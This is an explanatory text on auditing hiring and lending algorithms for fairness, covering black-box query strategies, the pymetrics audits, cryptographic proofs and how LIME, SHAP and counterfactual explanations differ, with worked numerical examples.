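Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between $0 and $100,000. The auditor submits an applicant who earns $50,000. If the lender approves, the cut-off must be lower, so she tries $25,000 and keeps halving the range. After ten queries, she knows the cut-off to within about $100. She can then apply it to the incomes on her list to calculate each group's approval rate without querying the lender again. Random sampling would have taken about 1,540 queries and given a less precise answer.

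In general, the auditor starts with every model in a known family and discards those that disagree with the answers she receives. She uses these answers to choose her next query, which is why Yan and Zhang call the audit active. She can stop once all the remaining candidates have nearly the same gap, even if she hasn't identified the model. Computing the best sequence of queries is generally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also offer a practical method that comes reasonably close to it.

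Yan and Zhang work out the reduction in queries for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as a credit scorecard does. Their method searches along one input at a time, much as in the income example. If the inputs within each group follow a multidimensional bell curve, the number of queries rises roughly in line with the number of inputs and hardly depends on the precision.

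For a model with 20 inputs, their formula gives about 470 queries to estimate one group's approval rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 520 to estimate it to within 2. Random sampling needs about 380 and 2,400 queries, respectively. Their method is therefore slightly worse at the coarser precision, and it is better only when the auditor wants a precise estimate of a fairly small model.

To search along one input, the auditor also has to submit applicants with extreme values of that input, and a real lending system might reject their forms before the model scores them. With a résumé screener, she may not control the inputs at all, because the vendor's software selects what to extract from the document she submits.

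The savings in queries disappear for very flexible models. In the income example, the auditor can infer from one approval at $50,000 that everyone who earns more will be approved too. If a model could give any pattern of answers, she could infer nothing about one applicant from its decision about another. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for a family of models that can fit any labelling of the applicants, the range of gaps compatible with the answers depends only on the share of each group the auditor has queried. On a scale where the gap can run from −1 to 1, the width of that range is 2 minus the sum of the two shares. After she has queried 10% of each group, the width is still 1.8. Which people she chooses makes no difference, so no strategy can beat random sampling.

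Yan and Zhang prove a related limit for model families that are flexible but not unlimited. Suppose the auditor wants precision ε, and the family can label some set of more than about 1/ε² cases in every possible way. Then, for some populations, no method does much better than random sampling. For a precision of 2 percentage points, 1/ε² is 2,500, and a large neural network can easily fit that many arbitrary labels.

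When an auditor chooses people at random, those she leaves out are unlikely to differ much as a group from those she queries. Random sampling therefore works even though the answers leave almost every gap possible. The 770 people per group are enough whether the tool is a scorecard or a neural network with a billion weights.

An auditor may also want to know where a gap is largest. Ajarra and Basu propose submitting applicants in pairs, one from each group, and learning only how the two decisions differ. If she sorts many of these comparisons by income, for instance, she can find the income levels where the groups' approval rates differ most. Ajarra and Basu warn that the result does not measure how much the model relies on income or prove that income causes the gap. It could still help her decide what to test next, which was the difficulty in the example of the portable X-ray machines.

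### When the model changes after the audit

All these estimates describe one fixed model, but vendors often replace their models. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, January 2026) sets out what an auditor must assume for her verdict to still hold after the model is replaced.

For her verdict to carry over to a new model, the auditor must know the class of models it will come from, for example small neural networks of a certain design. She does not need to know what kind of model she originally audited. The new model must also preserve the property she measured, so her verdict carries over only to candidates whose demographic parity gap matches that of the audited model within a set tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these candidates the "prospect class".

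Finally, the class of candidates must not be too complex. Ajarra and Basu measure its complexity by the SP dimension, named after statistical parity (another term for demographic parity). Roughly, it reflects how many distinct patterns of unequal treatment the candidates could produce on a set of people from both groups. If the dimension is finite, a finite sample is enough to find a candidate with the right gap, and the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the dimension and to 1/ε². Classes with no limit on the labellings they can fit cannot be audited this way. Real models have finitely many parameters, so in practice the obstacle is the number of cases needed.

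The auditor may need many cases, because the sample has to be accurate for every candidate model at once. For 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the paper's bound is about 86,000 cases, using its constants as stated. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments used far fewer. In one, Ajarra and Basu began with a logistic regression trained on records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and considered replacing it with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, their estimate of the gap was off by 2.3 points.

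The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the update preserves the gap, which someone has to check. An auditor who can query the new model could simply measure its gap again with another 1,540 submissions. The method is more useful to a lender that wants to know in advance which replacements would keep its favourable verdict, though the guarantee holds only for the same population of applicants.

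A provider may also behave differently when it is being audited. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026), among other recent work, sets bounds on what a finite audit can certify.

### Identical CVs, different scores

In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score how well each applicant matches a job. Its staff opened free-trial accounts as an employer, according to its *Technical Annex* (2026). They posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and submitted the same CV once to each advertisement.

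Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, reports that Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. The scores also varied when the testers sent all ten copies to a single advertisement. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's CV, giving eight of the ten copies a 28% match, but its scores for identical copies of another CV, written by ChatGPT, ranged from 55% to 78%.

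Two different scores for the same CV and the same job are enough to prove that something else affects the score. How often this would change an applicant's outcome is harder to estimate. Two of the ten legal officer scores were below 6, the threshold that the testers later set for automatic rejection. That suggests a 20% chance of rejection, but ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

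When the testers switched on the threshold, Talenteria did not apply it consistently. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. It also did not assign three legal officer applications, including one that scored 7, to any category.

Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the text of the advertisement, even though these had unfilled placeholders for a degree or university. Privacy International suggests keyword matching as a possible reason. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) denied any deliberate preference for AI-written CVs but agreed that a CV tailored to an advertisement may score better because it contains more matching terms. The test could not establish whether keyword matching was the reason, because the two versions of each CV differed in both wording and content. An outside tester could test this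 more directly by adding only the advertisement's keywords to the human CV.

Other results are harder to explain from outside. On Manatal, the testers added a requirement for proficiency in one of six languages, and a candidate's match score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The varying scores might come from randomness in the language model, from the software that reads the CVs or from a fault elsewhere in the platform. Each cause would need a different repair, and an auditor cannot tell them apart through repeated submissions alone. Both platforms supplied written summaries of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but these also varied between identical candidates and did not explain how the platform reached the score.

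The test of Talenteria's video interviews was less controlled, because the automated interviewer sometimes asked different follow-up questions or repeated itself. The testers gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

Privacy International did not compare protected groups, so its results can't be used to estimate a demographic parity gap. An audit of that gap could miss the random differences it found between equally qualified applicants, because such differences tend to even out across groups.

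Random scores also affect the choice of audit method. The sample-size formula still holds for partly random decisions if the randomness is independent from one applicant to the next. But Yan and Zhang's active method assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same query. In the income example, one chance refusal at $50,000 would send the auditor to the wrong half of the range, and every later query would narrow the search around a wrong cut-off.

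Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria accepted that its evaluations may vary somewhat, and pointed out that human recruiters also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 models to its GPT-5 models, changed its scoring and let recruiters override the scores. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, and some of its customers can choose which OpenAI model to use. Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. An auditor of such a platform might therefore report on a version that had already been replaced several times, and that some employers might never have used.

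## What does access to code, data and deployment records add?

Privacy International proved that Talenteria gave identical CVs different scores but could not find out why. Someone with the platform's source code and logs could probably have traced the cause. Researchers disagree about how much of this material an auditor needs. The hiring company pymetrics is a good test case because outside researchers have studied it twice, with different kinds of access.

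### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none. Random sampling can still estimate averages, such as an approval rate, but it is likely to miss rare failures. If a credit model makes a serious error on one application in 100,000, an auditor who submits 1,540 at random has about a 1.5% chance of seeing one.

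With white-box access, an auditor can follow the gradients to change an application step by step until the model gives an absurd result, instead of waiting for such a case to turn up. She can also examine what information about people the model encodes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's activations, she can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, she has stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to users' politics. She could run the same test for race on a neural network that screens résumés, although finding information about race inside the network would not prove that it affects the score.

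Outside-the-box access helps an auditor choose what to test. For instance, if she learns that an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data, she knows which biases to look for. The developer's own test results let her concentrate on what it has not yet examined. They may also show that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask which kind of access an auditor needs. They argue that training data alone is not enough, because the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. For the same reason, they consider the training procedure alone insufficient, as is the model's architecture without its weights.

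Such materials can still give an auditor good reason for suspicion. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify this choice. But they consider black-box access to the trained model the minimum for a meaningful audit, because only the trained model shows what the tool does.

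They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part. Black-box testing has its own advantages. An auditor who only submits queries learns few trade secrets, can start before the tool goes into use, and can test situations that have not yet arisen. She can also reuse her test when the vendor redesigns the model, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

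The two positions are partly compatible, because a minimum need not be enough. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or how to correct a fault, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the second point. The two groups disagree about how much more access auditors should get. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can tailor an audit to the internals of every tool, and they worry about trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues consider the risk of leaks manageable, since auditors could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit from one another.

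They also differ over how far to trust a system's answers to queries. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur also list manipulation among the problems for future work. Their guarantee therefore holds only if the auditor queries the model that real applicants face and the vendor cannot recognise those queries.

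Cen and Alur make a good case that queries are enough to calculate a measure of outcomes such as the impact ratio, but only if the auditor knows what the real applicants are like. That condition was crucial at pymetrics.

### The audit that pymetrics passed

pymetrics screened job applicants with online games instead of CVs. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a client, the company asked at least 50 of the client's successful employees to play, and trained the model to distinguish them from a comparison group of past players. The model then recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the employees.

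If most of those employees belonged to one race, the model might learn to favor that race, so pymetrics tested each model before release. It ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with protected groups equally represented. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the company's data scientist had to find another model. pymetrics claimed it never released a model that failed.

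Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how outside researchers from Northeastern University checked this claim in the summer of 2020, with pymetrics' cooperation. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the Northeastern researchers chose the tests and kept them secret from the company. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, which it paid before receiving the findings so that it could not make payment depend on them. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the researchers discussed it publicly.

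Wilson and colleagues received the source code and the working files from seven client projects, including all the data for one of them. The models were fairly simple, with 64 inputs, and the researchers considered them interpretable. None used race or sex as an input. The researchers tried to get a biased model through by inventing data about a client's employees, but every route through the code led to the fairness test, so they could not bypass it. They also filled in missing game results by several methods, and the model they were checking still passed.

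The researchers could not have found some of this through queries alone. For example, the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing a model without running the fairness test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers thought gave reasonable protection.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within stated limits. They had not examined whether the games predicted performance at work, or how the company checked its models once they were in use. They assumed that the code and data they saw matched what the company used, and a live demonstration supported this. They could not establish whether the bias group resembled the applicants for a particular job, but this worried them less because pymetrics said that it retested its models on real applicants and replaced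 any that failed.

### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what the models did in use. pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information from their paper but could not veto its findings. They used the applicants' game results and scores but did not inspect the models' weights.

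In aggregate, the records looked acceptable. pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. In an earlier analysis, the company's own researchers had also found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the most selected group was statistically significant. For significance they used a z-test, which divides the difference between two selection rates by the standard error it would have if the true rates were equal. The result has to be at least 1.96. Suppose a position selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.5, the overall selection rate is 45%, and

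z = 0.30 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 4.3

This position shows adverse impact. If each group had only ten applicants, the same selection rates would give a z of 1.3, and the position would not count as showing adverse impact.

Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold meant to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. They also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. Of the 772 remaining positions where they could test the treatment of Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed adverse impact, compared with 136 without the correction.

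The 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 29 of every 100 they sent. Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 47 of 883 positions (5.32%), and those 47 received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications. Because many more Asian people applied, their shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reported this figure and named Harver as the platform's current owner. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

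### What pooling hid, and what the code could not show

Opposite gaps in two positions can cancel out in a pooled impact ratio, as in the earlier example of men and women. Suppose a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for position 1, and 80% and 50% for position 2. If 100 people from each group apply for each position, the tool selects 110 of the 200 applicants in each group, or 55%. The pooled impact ratio is therefore 1, even though the ratio is 0.5 against Black applicants for position 1 and about 0.63 against White applicants for position 2.

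Cancellation on this scale is unlikely to be the main explanation at pymetrics, because so few positions there disadvantaged White applicants. The pooled ratio can also look high because positions with equal selection rates dilute the effect of an unequal one. Suppose four positions attract equal numbers of applicants and each selects 60% of the White ones. Three also select 60% of Black applicants, but the fourth selects only 36%, a ratio of 0.6. Overall, 54% of Black applicants succeed, and the pooled ratio is 0.90, the same as in pymetrics's records. A vendor could therefore put a quarter of Black applicants through an unequal model and still comfortably pass a pooled test.

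Sorting the positions by type of occupation didn't help much either. Architecture and engineering was the only category in which a group's combined ratio fell below 0.8.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths standard job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors of hiring tools should do the same. This seems right, since someone rejected for a finance job isn't helped if the vendor's tool selects many warehouse applicants elsewhere. Yet the example audit in New York City's rules pools records from several employers. A drawback of testing each job separately is that each test includes fewer applicants. An auditor should also decide how to group the data before seeing the results, or she could keep dividing it until something looked unfair.

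Pooling does not explain why Wilson and colleagues found nothing wrong, because pymetrics tested its models one at a time. A more likely reason is that the bias group differed from the people who applied. For example, a model might favour quick reactions, and the Black and White players in the bias group might react equally quickly on average. If a particular job attracts mostly young White applicants and older Black ones, the model will recommend a larger share of the White applicants because they tend to react faster. Nobody could discover this from the code, because the disparity depends on who applies.

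Other explanations are possible. The researchers saw only seven completed projects, and other models may have had different faults. The hiring records also run for more than two years after the audit, and pymetrics may have changed its methods in that time. Neither study explains why the company's checks on real applicants did not prevent the disparities. Still, both sets of findings can be true, because the code may have run the fairness test exactly as pymetrics claimed and the test may have poorly predicted what would happen to applicants.

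### Gaps in the records

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the missing answers. They expect their results to understate the problem, since they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race, and more than half of the positions were never tested for effects on Black applicants.

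This is reasonable for the number of people affected but less certain for the share of positions. If Black applicants who withheld their race did better at the games than those who stated it, some of the 82 positions might not show adverse impact once the records were complete. Chance also inflates the gap between any group and whichever group did best, which makes adverse impact somewhat easier to find. The 10.62% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

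Missing data also affect who wins a dispute. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a court case, where the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator presumes that a tool complies, an employer does best to hand over as little data as possible. Its tool could have an impact ratio of 0.5 and still pass the z-test, as in the example with ten applicants in each group. If the regulator presumes that the tool does not comply, the employer has a reason to collect and supply enough records to prove that it does. That would be hard on small employers, which may never have enough applicants to do so.

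Bommasani and colleagues list other limits. They had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or how well the models predicted success at work, so they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring practice illegal. They treated every score below 0.5 as a rejection but did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. Tools that read résumés may behave differently from tools that score games.

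Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, is less cautious and states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot support this, because it did not compare pymetrics with how the same employers would have hired without it. Bommasani and colleagues mention an experiment in which economists sent fictitious applications to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment measured something different, so the two percentages do not show that the games were worse.

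### The same applicant at many employers

The records also linked each person's applications to different employers, which let Bommasani and colleagues check whether the same people were being rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only roughly 3% of these applicants would have been rejected every time. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them with several employers. Companies also shared 42 of the models, and a person rejected by one of these would get the same result wherever it was used.

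To find out whether these applicants were choosing the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of real applicants through its other models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But a person who applied to a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

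Like any black-box test, this experiment needed only inputs and outputs. It was informative because the inputs came from real applicants and the researchers could submit each one to hundreds of models. An audit of a single model, even with access to every weight and line of code, would not have exposed the pattern.

### Proof without publication

Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics's code and data on a virtual machine that the company had set up to prevent leaks of confidential information. Everyone else had to trust the researchers' account of what they found. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which auditors write their tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one. Cryptography can reduce the trust that such arrangements require.

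Kroll and colleagues set out the idea in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the vendor cannot later substitute different weights without being caught. The vendor then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could prove, for example, that the model it committed to produced a particular applicant's score from the details she submitted.

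Kroll and colleagues mainly wanted to establish what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker fixed the rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody. A lender that consistently applied an unfair rule would meet this standard.

Newer methods can prove claims about fairness. *FairProof* (2024), by Yadav and colleagues, lets a lender using a small neural network prove to an applicant that the model would give the same answer to anyone sufficiently similar to her, whatever their race or sex. A vendor can also seal test data along with the model and prove that the impact ratio on those data is at least 0.8.

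All these proofs cover only the sealed numbers, so they cannot establish that the test data resemble real applicants, that people's race is correctly recorded, or that a label such as "good employee" means what it should. pymetrics could have published a valid proof that every model passed its test on the bias group, including the models behind the 82 positions. To expose those positions, it would have had to prove the impact ratio for each position from applicants' records, and someone outside the company would have had to check that no applications were missing. Applicants could help if each received a receipt and could confirm that the sealed records included their application. But the calculation would still leave out everyone who had not stated their race.

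## How do the main explanation methods work, and what does each tell an auditor?

Post-hoc explanation methods are meant to show a refused applicant why his score was low. A cryptographic proof can establish that the lender used the same model for everyone, but not why the model gave him that score. Explanations may also help an auditor choose which inputs to test. Each method explains a different aspect of a decision, so two accurate explanations of the same refusal can seem to contradict each other.

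A very small loan model makes this easier to see. The lender computes

score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × postcode rating

and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Incomes, on the lender's scale, are either 0.4 or 0.8, equally often in each of two racial groups of the same size. Everyone in group A lives where the postcode rating is 1, and everyone in group B lives where it is 0. Race is not an input.

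| | Income 0.4 | Income 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (rating 1) | 0.70, approved | 0.90, approved |
| Group B (rating 0) | 0.20, refused | 0.40, refused |

The lender therefore approves all of group A and refuses all of group B. Suppose an auditor wants to explain why it refused a man from group B with an income of 0.8 and a score of 0.40. The formula is short enough to understand without a special method, so the auditor can check each explanation against the real computation.

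### A simple model around one case

Even a very complicated model may behave simply among cases that closely resemble one another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the refusal with LIME, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Make up several thousand variants of the applicant, with different incomes and postcode ratings.
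2. Submit each variant to the lender's model and record its score.
3. Give the most weight to the variants that most resemble him.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the scores.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term measures how far g's outputs are from those of the original model f, with the weights π giving more influence to cases near the one being explained. The second term penalises g's complexity.

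The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation, also called a local surrogate. For the loan model they would be about 0.5 for income and 0.5 for postcode rating, so raising either input by 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the score. The analyst needs only black-box access to find these weights.

She has to decide how far from the applicant to look. Suppose she explains the decision instead of the score, and uses only variants whose income and rating are within 0.05 of his. The lender refuses every one of them, so both inputs get a weight of zero. If she widens the neighbourhood until it includes some approvals, both weights become positive.

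Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of how LIME might help an auditor. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held out for testing. In LIME's explanation of one prediction, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that the accuracy figure did not expose, much like the hospital markers on the X-rays. But they also warn that an input can matter near one case and not across the model as a whole, or the reverse.

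### Dividing a score among its inputs

LIME's equal weights show how the score would change, but not how much this man's own income and postcode contributed to it. To estimate those contributions, an analyst can use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

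The analyst first has to work out what the score would be if the model had only some of the inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from a background dataset, here all the lender's applicants, and averages the resulting scores. This average is v(S), where S is the set of inputs that keep the man's own values.

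- With neither input known, v is 0.55, the average score.
- With only his income known, v is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.
- With only his postcode rating known, v is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30.
- With both known, v is his actual score, 0.40.

The contribution of input i, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, including the empty set. M is the number of inputs and |S| is the number in the set. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the inputs in S would come before i if someone added them all in random order. With two inputs, this is one half for each set, so

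income: ½ × (0.65 − 0.55) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) = +0.10

postcode rating: ½ × (0.30 − 0.55) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.65) = −0.25

SHAP starts from the baseline of 0.55, adds 0.10 for income and subtracts 0.25 for postcode, which gives the score of 0.40. LIME gave the two inputs equal weight, while SHAP attributes two and a half times as much to the postcode. Both are right, because SHAP also counts how far each input is from the average, and the man's income is 0.2 above average while his postcode rating is 0.5 below. Group membership gets no attribution because it is not an input.

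The order of the inputs makes no difference here because the lender adds them. If the lender multiplied them instead, the average score would be 0.30 and this man would score 0. His income would raise the average by 0.10 if it came first, but would add nothing if it came after his postcode's rating of zero. The Shapley value averages these two effects and gives income 0.05, which leaves −0.35 for the postcode.

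The contributions also depend on which output the analyst explains. If she explains the lender's decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the baseline is the approval rate of 0.5. Income then contributes nothing and the postcode contributes −0.5, because an applicant in a zero-rated area would be refused at either of the incomes on record.

A model with 20 inputs has over a million sets of inputs to average over, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights chosen to reproduce the Shapley values. These estimates can be rough. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explained a model's forecast of hourly bicycle rentals using 100 background cases. The hour of the day appeared to lower the forecast by 10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With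 the full test set, the interval was 0 to 5.1. An auditor who receives Shapley values without a margin of error cannot tell whether they even have the right signs.

### Compared with whom?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes SHAP as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its average output. There may be no real case with the average output. In the loan example, the average is 0.55, and nobody has that score. A refused applicant probably wants to know why he did worse than the people who got loans, and the analyst can answer that by using those people as the baseline.

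| Compared with | Baseline | Income | Postcode rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| Approved applicants | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Refused applicants | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| An imaginary applicant with zero for both | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Every row is correct. Compared with other refused applicants, the man's postcode made no difference, because they all have the same rating. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning postcodes could choose that baseline, or the one with zeros, without stating anything false. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, so there may be no obviously right baseline to hold the lender to.

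The effect also appears in a model trained on real loans from Lending Club. Merrick and Taly examined a high-income borrower whom the model would reject. When they compared the borrower's application with all applications, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk of default. When they compared it only with accepted applications, these factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons.

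In another credit model, even the largest factor changed with the reference group. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained the score of one customer who had defaulted. Monthly income was the largest factor when they compared the customer with all applicants or with those who had repaid. When they compared the customer with other defaulters, the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more. An auditor therefore needs to know the reference group to interpret a Shapley value, and she should probably choose it herself.

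Correlated inputs are a further difficulty because Kernel SHAP normally fills in a missing input without considering the known ones. It may, for example, combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. *RelShap* (2026) calls default Kernel SHAP the most widely deployed version of this approach. The alternative is to fill in values only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs, as Lundberg and Lee did in their original definition of SHAP.

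Suppose the analyst adds race to the inputs, although the lender's formula does not use it. Under the default approach, race gets zero. Under the alternative, knowing that the man belongs to group B is as informative as knowing his rating, so race and postcode each get −0.125. Merrick and Taly show how this could mislead an audit for discrimination. Their invented model recommends every man and no women for a job with a moving company, but the alternative version of SHAP gives a man's lifting ability as much credit as his sex because the two are correlated.

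Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten variables. All seven received some attribution. Lundberg and Lee had proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of their kind with three desirable properties, one of which is that the contributions add up to the output. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that this uniqueness means little when there are so many ways to define the payoff. The proof guarantees a unique division once someone has defined the payoff, but an auditor would have to check that definition.

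### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A refused applicant may care less about how the lender arrived at a score of 0.40 than about how to reach 0.50. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling applicants what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can use this information without knowing anything about the model.

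To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's score, y′ is the score he needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real applicant x and the altered applicant x′. The search raises λ, the weight given to reaching y′, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The man in the loan example needs another 0.10 points, and the answer depends on what the lender allows to change:

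- If only income can change, he needs 1.0 instead of 0.8.
- If only the postcode rating can change, he needs 0.2 instead of 0.
- If both can change and the lender measures distance in a straight line, he needs an income of 0.9 and a rating of 0.1.
- If both must take values that already occur in the lender's records, he needs a rating of 1, because no recorded income is high enough.

A lender that treats postcodes as fixed will send him the first answer. That answer is true, but it omits that someone with a rating of 1 would be approved with no income.

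The nearest answer also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread. Here that is 0.2 for income and 0.5 for the postcode rating. Raising income by 0.2 then counts as a change of 1, and raising the rating by 0.2 counts as 0.4, so the lender would report the postcode rating. If the rating can only be 0 or 1, changing it counts as 2, and income is again the nearest answer.

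A demonstration of the problem used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student needed a higher predicted grade to reach the average. With a plain measure of distance, the suggested change was to raise her earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the recommended measure, she could keep her grades but would need an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

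For the two Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which proved that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network had scored everyone. An auditor who saw only the white students' explanations would have missed the dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that leaves out a protected trait is no evidence that the trait was irrelevant.

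US credit law instead requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes official guidance that suggests naming the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The man's income earned him 0.40 points against an average of 0.30, and his postcode earned 0 against 0.25. The notice would therefore give his postcode as the reason and not mention income, whereas a counterfactual that held the postcode fixed would mention only income.

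Barocas and colleagues think a counterfactual may therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change. It can also be bad advice. If a lender tells someone to earn more, she might move to a better-paid job and lose points for length of employment, an input the explanation left out. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) deals with part of this problem by separating inputs that a person can change freely from those that change only as a result of others, but someone still has to decide which kind an input such as postcode is.

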